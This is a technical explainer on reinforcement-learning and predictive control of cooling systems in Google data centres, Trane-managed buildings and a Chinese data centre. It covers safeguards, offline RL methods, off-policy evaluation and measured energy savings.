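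When a live data centre followed the recommendations, its cooling used 40% less energy. Its overhead, the part of PUE above 1, fell by only 15%, because overhead also includes power distribution and other losses. At a PUE of 1.12, for example, a 15% cut in overhead saves about 1.6% of the building's energy. Evans and Gao plot one typical test day, when PUE dropped sharply after the recommendations were switched on and jumped back after they were switched off. These sudden changes are good evidence that the recommendations caused the saving, but one day is too little data to estimate the saving over a whole year.

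The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, so they asked whether it could act by itself. In the resulting system, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a program in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use. It sends the best combination within the safety limits to the plant, which carries it out. Some of its choices surprised the engineers. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao gave the example of the system reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, when conventional practice was to increase it.

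### Eight safeguards

Direct control removed the operator who had checked each recommendation. Google replaced that check with eight mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions whose predicted results are too uncertain |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the plant's own limits |
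| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits during learned control |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant into a neutral state if learned control breaks a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes of settings during a failover |
| Rules as backup | Keeps the conventional controller ready to take over |
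| Human override | Lets an operator end learned control at any time |

Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use, knowing this would reduce the savings. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Both the narrow range and the uncertainty check restrict exploration. If a system rules out every action whose predicted outcome is uncertain, it collects little data on those actions, and its predictions for them stay uncertain.

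### What the nine-month graph can show

In the first nine months of direct control, the improvement over the plants' earlier performance rose from 12% to around 30%. Performance was measured in kilowatts per ton, the power a plant draws for each ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed). Over the same period, the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao plot the two curves together and attribute the improvement to the additional data.

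The graph cannot establish this, because other things changed too. It covers September 2017 to July 2018, which includes the system's first winter. One operator praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduces the energy needed for cooling. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect cold weather that gave the system more room to save. Engineers may also have improved the software or relaxed limits during this period. In addition, the improvement is a trailing twelve-month figure. If its window at first included months before direct control, the curve would have risen as those months dropped out, even if the policy hadn't changed.

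The number of examples is also hard to interpret. It grew by almost 70 million in nine months, but one plant observed every five minutes produces only about 79,000 samples in that time. At one example per sample, the growth would require nearly 900 plants. Gamble and Gao mention only "multiple" data centres and do not define a training example, so they may have counted several examples for each five-minute step. Readers therefore cannot tell from the graph how many days of operation the 30% improvement required.

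### Two chiller plants and their rules

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it at two sites with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls. One was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Live tests like these are uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classifies 28 studies of control methods for data centres, mostly from their abstracts. Eighteen relied on simulation alone, and only five had evidence from physical equipment or a production facility.

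Each plant has two loops of water. The first carries heat from the building to the *chillers*, which work like large refrigerators. The chillers pass the heat to the second loop, the condenser loop, and cooling towers outside release it by evaporation. Running the towers harder uses more fan energy but makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers use less energy. The best balance depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running.

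A set of rules called the *sequence of operations* normally determines which machines run and what their setpoints are. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over most of these decisions but left the machines' own controllers in place. At one site it controlled twelve settings, including the water temperature of each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F), the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of towers in use. It received 50 measurements and acted every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in that time.

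The engineers and facility managers wrote down 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later measurements, such as water temperatures. A program can always obey the limits on settings, because it knows each setting before sending it. To obey the limits on later measurements, it has to predict those measurements, and its predictions may be wrong.

### How the controller chooses an action

At each step, BCOOLER goes through the following procedure:

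1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on settings. Most are close to the current ones, with a few larger changes.
2. Ten neural networks each predict the energy use and the 24 limited quantities that would follow from every combination.
3. It discards each combination that might break a limit on a later measurement.
4. From the rest, it usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of steps it explores instead.

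The ten networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Where the data are plentiful, they tend to agree. Where the data are sparse, each network fills the gap differently, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of ignorance. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of their predictions for a quantity with an upper limit $u$. BCOOLER keeps an action only if

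$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

with α set to 1. Suppose the supply water must stay below 45 °F. An action with a predicted maximum of 44.2 °F passes if the spread is 0.5 °F, but not if it is 1 °F.

The spread in the energy predictions has opposite effects in the two modes:

$$\text{normal choice:}\quad \min_a\left[\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E\right] \qquad\qquad \text{exploration:}\quad P(a) \propto e^{\beta\left(-\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E\right)}$$

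Say action A has a predicted power of 500 kW with a spread of 10, and action B has 495 kW with a spread of 30. Normally, the controller adds the spread to the prediction, which gives 510 for A and 525 for B, and chooses A because its power is less likely to turn out high. When exploring, it subtracts the spread instead, which gives 490 for A and 465 for B. B is then more likely to be chosen, because it might turn out much better than predicted. The parameter β controls how strongly exploration favours the action with the better score. Exploratory actions must still stay within the predicted limits, and they take up only about 14 steps in a full day of control.

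If no action remains after the third step, the old rules take over. They also take over if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a permitted amount, or if anyone on either team is uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane's staff then have to flip a switch to restore learned control.

### How the networks learn from each day

Q-learning's corrections rely on the highest predicted value in the next state. On logged data, that value may belong to an action nobody has tried, so a lucky guess can spread from state to state. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training only on measured outcomes. The target for energy is the average power over the next 15 minutes, or three steps:

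$$y_E(t) = \frac{1}{3}\left(P_t + P_{t+1} + P_{t+2}\right)$$

The target is the highest value in the same 15 minutes for a quantity with an upper limit, and the lowest value for a quantity with a lower limit.

The networks predict what happens if the plant takes action *a* now and the controller that produced the data then carries on as before. Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome improves on that controller by one decision. The plant then runs under the improved policy. The next day, the engineers retrain the networks with the new samples, and the policy improves again. This is the batch-learning loop with one round a day, formally called *policy iteration*.

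Looking only 15 minutes ahead reduces the amount of data needed. If the permitted error is a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, the worst-case number of samples grows in proportion to the horizon, so cutting the horizon from 100 steps to three reduces it about thirtyfold. But the networks then cannot learn about slower effects. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so stopping one required predicting whether the others could meet demand for that long. The engineers therefore wrote rules for the number of running chillers and used the networks for the rest, except the order in which chillers start. They left that under its old control because it changes only every few weeks and affects how evenly the machines wear.

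### A year of logs that taught the networks to ignore actions

Neither building had an accurate simulator, so all the data came from the plants. Running the learned controller produced about 300 samples a day, or around 10,000 a month. Facility managers expected it to match the old rules within a few weeks, after perhaps 6,000 samples. There was also less than a year of logs from running the plants under the old rules, or up to 100,000 samples.

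These logs were a poor source for learning the effects of actions. The rules were deterministic, and many settings had the same value throughout the record, so a network couldn't learn from it what a different value would do. The temperature setpoint of the condenser water, for example, hardly varied. On the Google server floor, the actions did vary, but they followed the state too closely to separate their effects from those of the state.

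The networks could also go wrong in far more ways than a linear model, because each had more than 800,000 weights, with two separate hidden layers of 128 units for each output. When trained on the logs, they often predicted energy from the weather, the load and other measurements without using the settings at all. Those measurements were enough to predict the logged data with low error. But such networks predicted much the same result for all 100,000 combinations of settings, so they were useless for choosing among them.

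### Testing a network's response to actions

Ordinary prediction error could not reveal this fault, so the engineers wrote tests of cause and effect. Each test takes a recorded moment, changes one setting while holding everything else fixed, and compares the change in the prediction with a known answer. One test switches from two running chillers to a single chiller. The correct change depends on load, because two chillers use more power than one at about 200 tons but less at 800 tons. Another test raises or lowers a chiller's 42 °F setpoint by half a degree.

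Luo and colleagues assembled a few dozen such relationships from the advice of cooling experts and an analysis of the logs, and software turned them into a large set of tests. They combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}_{r}\ \operatorname{mean}_{d}\ \frac{\left|\widehat{\Delta}_{d,r} - \Delta_{d,r}\right|}{n_r}$$

Here $\widehat{\Delta}_{d,r}$ is the predicted change for relationship *r* at data point *d*, $\Delta_{d,r}$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to put a new model in control, ahead of prediction error.

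The tests can catch a network that contradicts established engineering, because the expected answers come from experts and from the same logs. They cannot check an effect that nobody knew about, such as the reduced water flow that surprised Google's engineers, so that kind of effect still has to be tested on the plant.

### Fewer inputs and less data

The first remedy was to give the networks fewer inputs. The engineers started with the few settings that directly affect each prediction, then added measurements that improved it without masking the settings' effect. They kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. They also split each network into branches with their own inputs. A branch that predicts a flow rate may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while the energy branch needs almost every setting. These changes sometimes made the predictions less accurate overall,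 but Luo and colleagues accepted this because the networks' responses to actions were now much closer to what the tests required.

The networks still missed some effects, including how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. This was a serious gap because the pumps consume a lot of power. The engineers then discarded the logs recorded under the old rules and trained only on data that BCOOLER had collected, which was about a tenth as much. They hypothesize that the old rules changed the number of pumps together with other conditions, so the networks could not separate the pumps' effect on power from the effects of those conditions.

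The decision to discard the old data agrees with the result from the server floor, but it is weaker evidence because nobody compared the buildings' energy bills with and without those data. The old data had also helped supply the expected answers for the tests before the engineers discarded them.

BCOOLER's data were more varied partly because it explored on 5% of its steps. Its ordinary choices also changed with the daily retraining and with small differences between the predictions for competing actions. These changes probably contributed much of the variety, since they affected every step. But they depended on the networks already responding to the settings, because a network that ignored the settings would have predicted nearly the same result for every combination.

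### Drifting sensors and fouled chillers

Data was harder to accumulate because old samples did not stay valid. Mineral scale, dirt and corrosion build up inside a chiller over months and years, so it needs more power for the same cooling. Its efficiency jumps after a cleaning, and samples from before the cleaning no longer match its performance.

Sensors change too. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it is the same water that enters the building's main supply pipe, so the sensors at the two points should read nearly the same. Luo and colleagues found that the readings drifted apart, then jumped when a technician recalibrated the sensors. The software that passed BCOOLER's settings to the equipment also changed several times during the tests.

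BCOOLER learned to compensate for one such error, which the old rules could not detect. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the water therefore measured 43 °F in the pipe, colder than necessary. BCOOLER saved energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F.

A correction like this would become an error if a technician fixed the chiller's sensor, because the same 47 °F setting would then deliver water 2 °F above the limit. Daily retraining would include the new readings, but after a month of learned control, one new day makes up only about 3% of the data. Training only on recent samples would adapt the model faster, but it would lose what it had learned about the plant in other weather. The monitoring and the backup rules are needed partly to cover the period before the model has adapted.

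Many records were wrong from the start. The engineers found missing values, sensors stuck on one number and physically impossible readings. Some sensors also used different units from the limits that applied to them. The engineers repaired what they could and dropped the rest. Each plant needed its own data, but the checklist they compiled at the first site made the second much quicker to prepare.

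### Alternating days

At each site, the researchers alternated BCOOLER and the old rules daily for three months to separate the controller's effect from the weather's. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran equally often on each day of the week. Slow changes such as fouling affected both almost equally. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller.

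Even with alternation, one controller may happen to run on the hotter days, so the researchers grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load and compared the controllers only within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to conditions in which the plant spent more time.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned those rules before the test, so the saving over a typical plant might be larger. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high demand, the machines run close to full capacity, so there is less to decide. Part of the saving came from changing the balance between cooling towers and chillers, as BCOOLER usually set the condenser water colder than the old rules did.

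Each test took place between the hotter and colder parts of the year, so neither covered a full summer or winter. At one site, the saving grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that BCOOLER may have learned from more data, benefited from software fixes or had easier conditions in the autumn. The same explanations are possible for Google's nine-month graph. Comparing alternating days shows that BCOOLER was better than the rules over the whole period, but not why its lead grew.

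Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on measurements, at comparable rates. Some of those limits were too tight. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Several times the written limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times, they barred it from actions that the old controller could take. The engineers relaxed the limits during the project, so the violation rates partly reflect how well people had written the limits.

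Luo and colleagues report no *ablations*, tests that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. Each would have required running two versions side by side through a range of weather. They list eight groups of remedies for the difficulties they met. If each test took three months, testing these one after another at a single site would take two years, during which the plant would change. The savings are therefore evidence for the whole package, including the hand-written rules, the careful choice of inputs and the experts' advice, but they don't show how much the 5% exploration or the ensemble contributed.

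### Is Google's data-centre controller reinforcement learning?

Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) described Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning in the month it was announced, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) still does. Neither is strong evidence that it is. Data Centre Magazine also misreports the 15% cut in overhead as a 15% improvement in PUE itself, which would give any data centre with a PUE below about 1.18 an impossible PUE of less than 1. The announcements by Evans and Gao and by Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe networks that predict the results of actions and a program that picks the action with the best predicted result.

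*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the two commercial buildings as a field test of reinforcement learning, but not Google's data centres. To count the data centres, it would require a public first-hand source showing that their controller used reinforcement learning "rather than predictive control". However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, state that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. The same survey also describes BCOOLER as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" for those data centres.

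The disagreement is partly about what separates reinforcement learning from prediction. The model-predictive controller on the server floor planned a sequence of actions with a step-by-step model. BCOOLER's networks predict the total result over a fixed period given a single action, which makes them a value function. But with a horizon of only 15 minutes, this value function is close to an ordinary forecast, and hand-written rules handle the decisions whose effects take longer to appear. Someone who reserves the term reinforcement learning for methods that learn to plan far ahead could reasonably exclude both systems.

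The usual, broader definition of reinforcement learning requires only that a program learn from the results of its own actions, which BCOOLER clearly does. The 2018 system very probably does too, since its training data grew while it was in control and its designers attributed its improvement to the added data. The 2016 system is a weaker case, because it learned from historical records and people carried out its advice. If BCOOLER counts, the 2018 system's algorithm gives little reason to exclude it, though Google has published too little to settle the details.

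### Google and Trane in 2025 and 2026

Google now says little in public about learned control of its cooling plants. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a current page on its data centres, reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, compared with 1.54 for the data centres in an industry survey. It credits custom hardware and efficient design and doesn't mention a learned controller. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) likewise name hardware, software and clean energy as sources of lower emissions. Google may still be using the system, but there is no recent public figure to compare with the 30% from 2018.

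A large percentage cut in cooling energy would also save Google only a small share of its total energy. At a PUE of 1.09, everything other than computing uses 9% as much energy as the computers do. Even if all of that were cooling, a further 30% cut would save only about 2.5% of the total. At a PUE of 1.54, the same cut would save over 10%, so less efficient buildings have more reason to pay for the months of data and engineering.

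Trane has turned learned control into a commercial product, partly by acquiring BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that automates heating and cooling. Trane Technologies (2025) advertises a controller built into its existing building-management system and says it saves up to 25% of heating and cooling costs. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that BrainBox AI's software reduced energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, more than double the target, and that Amazon plans to extend it to more than 30 sites. This figure can't be compared directly with the 9% and 13% from the alternating days because we don't have details of how the reduction was measured.

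Trane Technologies' AI laboratory page lists automated control, forecasting and neural networks that incorporate physical laws, but mentions reinforcement learning only in the title of a paper about predicting people's thermostat preferences. The laboratory's latest controller uses model-predictive control, with a physics-constrained neural network that learns how fast temperatures change. In early testing it saved up to 19% of energy, over 3% better than the company's existing algorithms, according to Trane Technologies (2026). The company also says the controller needs less training data, which would shorten the preparation of each new building. Field trials are the next step.

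## A Chinese data centre controlled by a policy trained only on logs

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooling policy trained only on existing logs. In the Trane buildings, by contrast, Luo and colleagues could replace the old logs with new data because the learned controller ran the plant. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues considered trial and error on a working data centre too dangerous and an accurate simulator too hard to build, so they used 15 to 20 months of logs from the PID controllers of a large commercial data centre in China, which hosts a video-sharing website. The policy controlled cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. For the same amount of server energy, the units used 14 to 21% less energy than under PID control.

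### How learning from logs goes wrong

The Trane controller does not use Q-learning, because Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. With logged data, that value may be an overestimate for an action that was never tried. A small example shows how large the resulting error can be.

Suppose the old controller always ran the fans at 50% on warm afternoons, and the network correctly estimates the value of that speed at 60. Ten other speeds are worth 55 each, but none of them appear in the log, so each estimate has a random error with a typical size of 5. These errors average out to zero, but the largest of the ten is about 7.7 on average, so the highest estimate is about 62.7. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore usually choose one worth 55 over the one worth 60. With 1,000 untried combinations of settings,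 the highest estimate rises to about 71, so the overestimate grows with the number of untried actions.

The error also accumulates from step to step. If picking the highest estimate adds an error of δ at every step, the excess *e* in the learned values satisfies

$$e = \gamma\,(e + \delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, which Zhan and colleagues used, the excess grows to 99 times δ, and without new trials nothing corrects it.

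Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, produced this failure in simulations of a mixed-use building and a small data centre. They made one log of 3 million steps from a controller that was learning from scratch and exploring at every step. Both ordinary algorithms and those designed for offline learning learned good policies from it. The second log came from a fully trained controller, with random changes to only 10% of its actions. The actions in this log were better but much less varied, and the ordinary algorithms did far worse with it, while the offline ones still performed well.

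### Three ways to stay close to the logs

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the policy itself near the logged actions. They start from TD3, a standard algorithm with one network that chooses actions and two that estimate their value. It uses the smaller of the two estimates, which already reduces overestimation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Their version, TD3+BC (for "behaviour cloning", or copying), looks for the policy that maximises

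$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the action *a* in the log D. Suppose the log has the fans at 0.5 of full speed, and the estimated value rises by 4 between zero and full speed. With λ = 0.05, the best compromise is 0.5 + 0.05 × 4/2 = 0.6. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.9, so a larger λ lets the estimated values move the policy further from the logged action.

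Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the values instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimates for actions that the new policy favours and raises them for actions in the log. In a table with a separate entry for every action, the result is

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_B(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

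where *y* is the usual target for the entry and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy chooses an action five times as often as the old controller did, its estimate falls by 4α. For an action the old controller almost never took, the ratio is so large that the penalty outweighs any lucky guess. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned value of the new policy's actions is on average no higher than their true value.

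Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of an untried action. It learns a value V(s) for each state from the logged actions alone and uses that in place of the highest estimate. To favour the better logged actions, it minimises a lopsided squared error:

$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\right|\,\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2$$

With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 50 and half are worth 60, V settles at 59 instead of the average, 55. The final policy copies the logged actions but gives more weight to the better ones.

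All three methods need logs in which the old controller sometimes did different things in similar conditions. With logs from a deterministic controller, like those of the Trane buildings, they would mostly reproduce the old rules.

They also need a lot of data. Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beneath the Surface*, tested them on standard data sets from simulated robots that hop, run and walk, then cut each data set to about 10,000 samples. These are the average scores over twelve data sets, on a scale where 100 is the level of an expert policy:

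| Method | Full data (200,000 to 2 million samples) | About 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 81 | 15 |
| CQL | 83 | 23 |
| IQL | 83 | 22 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 84 | 49 |

Copying the logged actions scored 17 on the small data sets, and TD3+BC did no better. The method in the last row adds a rule about how physical systems change over time, and Zhan, who worked on both projects, applied a version of it to the data centre.

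### The server rooms and their logs

Ten or eleven cooling units blow cold air into each server room from both sides of the racks. Every five minutes, the policy receives about 80 measurements, including aisle temperature and humidity, the air and water temperatures at each unit, and the power the servers draw. It then sets the fan speed and water valve of every unit, which makes 22 actions in the room with 11 units.

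The data centre had about 180,000 samples from 20 months for Room A and about 140,000 from 15 months for Room B. These logs are large for a real plant but small for a problem with so many controls. If each of the 22 controls had only two settings, there would be 4.2 million combinations, 23 times the number of samples in Room A's log.

The logs also had poor coverage, because the PID controllers had run the units throughout and operators seldom changed their setpoints. Some fans ran at an almost constant speed for long periods. Zhan and colleagues therefore used physical knowledge in several parts of the system to make up for what the logs lacked.

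### A reward with the fan law built in

The reward for each step is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

$f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit *m*, $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor *n* in the cold aisles, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit *m*. The limit on $T_n$ is $\rho_T$ = 25 °C, and the limit on $L_m$ is $\rho_L$. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive.

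The power a fan uses rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at 60% move about as much air as one at 80% and one at 40%, but they use 25% less power. A policy that controls all the units together can save energy by balancing them, which independent PID controllers cannot do. The formula already includes the cube, so the learner does not have to learn this relation from the data.

The logarithms turn each temperature limit into a gradual penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 two degrees above it. Because the penalty starts below the limit, it encourages the policy to leave a margin. Zhan and colleagues set each weight β to one divided by the average size of its term in the logs, so that every term has a similar influence. When they multiplied $\beta_2$ by 5 and by 10 in a small test room, every version stayed within the temperature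 limit, and energy use for a given load changed by less than 5%.

### A network laid out like the room

A plain neural network would have to learn from data which of about 100 inputs affect one another. Zhan and colleagues built in much of this knowledge by drawing the room as a graph. Each cooling unit and sensor is a point, and links connect neighbouring sensors to each other and to nearby units. A *graph neural network* updates its description of each point using only the points linked to it, and applies the same weights across the graph, so data from one unit help it learn about the others. The linear model of Google's server floor also used the room's layout to limit and share its weights.

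The network turns each state and action into shorter lists of numbers, $z_s$ and $z_a$, which the value function uses instead of the raw measurements. When the researchers removed the graph and tested the model on Room B's data, its prediction errors grew, especially several steps ahead. They did not test how much the graph improved control.

### Predicting forwards and backwards

The laws of mechanics also hold with time reversed, so a film of a swinging pendulum looks normal when played backwards. Cheng and colleagues used this *time-reversal symmetry* as a source of information that does not depend on the size of the data set. But friction and irreversible actions break the symmetry, and so does heat, which flows only from hot to cold. The team therefore adopted a weaker condition, which Zhan and colleagues also used.

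The condition involves two models. The forward model *f* predicts the change from the current state to the next one. The reverse model *g* starts from the next state, is given the same action and predicts the change back. The two changes should cancel, so training penalises

$$\ell_{\text{sym}}(z_s, z_a) = \left\| f(z_s,z_a) + g\left(z_s + f(z_s,z_a),\, z_a\right)\right\|^2$$

For a single temperature, suppose *f* predicts that an aisle at 24 °C will cool by 0.4 °C. Starting from 23.6 °C, *g* should predict a change of +0.4 °C, back to 24 °C. If it predicts +0.1 °C instead, the penalty is (−0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.09.

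The condition gives the two models less freedom to fit chance patterns in a small dataset, because they must agree in opposite directions. The penalty can also be calculated for an action that is missing from the logs, because it compares two predictions and needs no measurement. A large mismatch suggests that the model predicts the effect of that action poorly.

But the two models can agree and still be wrong. In the earlier example of feedback on Google's server floor, the true system was x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u, yet the false model x′ = 0.7x fitted the log perfectly. The false model also passes the reversal test, since dividing x′ by 0.7 recovers x exactly, even though it implies that cooling has no effect. The symmetry condition can reduce errors from noise and small samples, but estimating the effect of an action still requires variation in the logs or other physical knowledge.

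Experiments support the weaker condition but show why the stronger one is risky. Cheng and colleagues removed every fast sample from the data of a simulated walking robot, and their method still learned to walk faster than any remaining sample. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the symmetry directly by adding reversed copies of recorded steps to the data. The copies sped up learning in reversible systems but hindered it in many irreversible ones, because they showed events that could never happen. In a server room, for example, a reversed record could show chilled air warming an aisle.

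Other symmetries can replace data. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) reports that a simulated robot arm generalised better when training required its policy or values to stay consistent as the whole task rotated by 90 degrees. The paper's full title states that structure matters more than "the amount of pessimism".

### The policy and its safeguards

The policy combines the TD3+BC objective with the symmetry condition:

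$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda_\alpha Q(\phi(s,\pi(s))) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(\phi(s,\pi(s)))\right]$$

where φ is the part of the network that produces $z_s$ and $z_a$. The first two terms balance estimated value against distance from the logged action, as before. The last steers the policy away from actions on which the forward and reverse models disagree. Of two actions equally far from the log, it favours the one whose effect the models can trace in both directions.

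The factor $\lambda_\alpha$ is a constant α divided by the average size of the value estimates, so the balance does not depend on the reward's scale. Zhan and colleagues tried values of α from 2.5 to 10 and found that policies trained with a higher α saved more energy, up to a point. This suggests that live results influenced which policy they chose, even though each candidate had learned only from logs.

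To avoid sudden changes, the system sends each unit the average of the policy's last five outputs. If the policy raises a fan from 50% to 60%, the command rises by two percentage points per step and reaches 60% after five. Training relies on penalties in the reward to keep temperatures within their limits and has no other mechanism to guarantee this. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties may not be enough in some conditions.

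### Judging a policy before it takes control

One method of off-policy evaluation, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to those of the old controller's runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a 12-step run is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{12}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

For example, an old controller might pick each of two actions with probability 0.5, while the new policy picks one of them with probability 0.9. Each step then multiplies a run's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the old controller took the new policy's preferred action, and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it didn't. A run with the preferred action at all 12 steps has a weight of 1.8¹², or about 1,157. Only one run in 4,096 is like this, so a few such runs dominate the estimate.

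The loss of information depends on the average of the squared weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \left(\frac{1.8^2+0.2^2}{2}\right)^{12} = 1.64^{12} \approx 379$$

The effective number of runs is about 379 times smaller than the actual number. Room A's 180,000 samples would make 15,000 one-hour runs, which would provide about as much information as 40 runs of the new policy. Over the eight-hour effective horizon, the logs would provide almost no information about the new policy.

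Even this calculation requires an old controller that sometimes acts at random. A PID controller is deterministic, so every action other than its usual one has probability zero. The weight for such an action is undefined because it requires dividing by that probability.

The usual direct estimate, *fitted Q evaluation*, avoids the weights by training a value function on the logs to predict the total reward if the new policy took over. Its estimates vary less than those from importance sampling, but for untried actions it relies on the same extrapolation as the policy it is supposed to check. If both overrate the same fan speed, the evaluation will score the policy too highly.

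A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two approaches. For a single decision it is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_B(a_i\mid s_i)}\left(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The first part is the model's prediction, and the second uses the logged rewards to correct it. If the two actions really earn 10 and 5, the new policy is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. A model that overrates the better action at 12 predicts 11.3. The old controller took that action in half the records and earned 2 less than predicted, so each of those records contributes a correction of (0.9 / 0.5) × (−2) = −3.6. Averaged over all records, the correction is −1.8, which lowers the estimate to the true value of 9.5. The method is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right, but it still needs records of the actions the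 new policy would take.

Zhan and colleagues ran off-policy evaluation tests and inspected the policy's recommendations without carrying them out. They do not report which estimates they used or how well these predicted the later savings, so the experiment provides little information about the accuracy of off-policy evaluation. Running the policy provided stronger evidence than these checks.

### Results in the server rooms

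The data centre's operator at first allowed the policy to control only four units in each room. After those tests succeeded, the researchers extended it to six and then to all of them. They measured efficiency as the energy the cooling units used, as a percentage of the energy the servers used:

| Controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5–6 May | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
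| Policy on 4 units | 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Policy on 6 units | 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units | 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These figures correspond to savings of 14 to 18% with four units, 16% with six, and 20 to 21% with all of them. The policy generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider. In a separate series of three-hour tests, savings also tended to increase as the policy controlled more units.

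The comparisons use different dates with similar server loads. The percentages for the autumn tests use PID results from May as the baseline, which cover only 14 hours in each room. Some of the difference could come from changes in the room or the water supply between May and November. Two before-and-after tests make it less likely that such changes explain all of it. In both, the energy ratio fell when the policy took over, while the server load, the incoming water temperature and the water pump speed stayed about the same.

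In a longer test, the policy controlled four units in Room B from 17 June to 1 July, and PID controllers ran the same units from 2 to 16 July. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, with the largest advantage at high loads. It also kept the hot aisle close to 30 °C, while under PID control the temperature clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C. This comparison is better evidence than the few hours of testing in May, but alternating the controllers daily, as in the Trane buildings, would have protected better against gradual changes.

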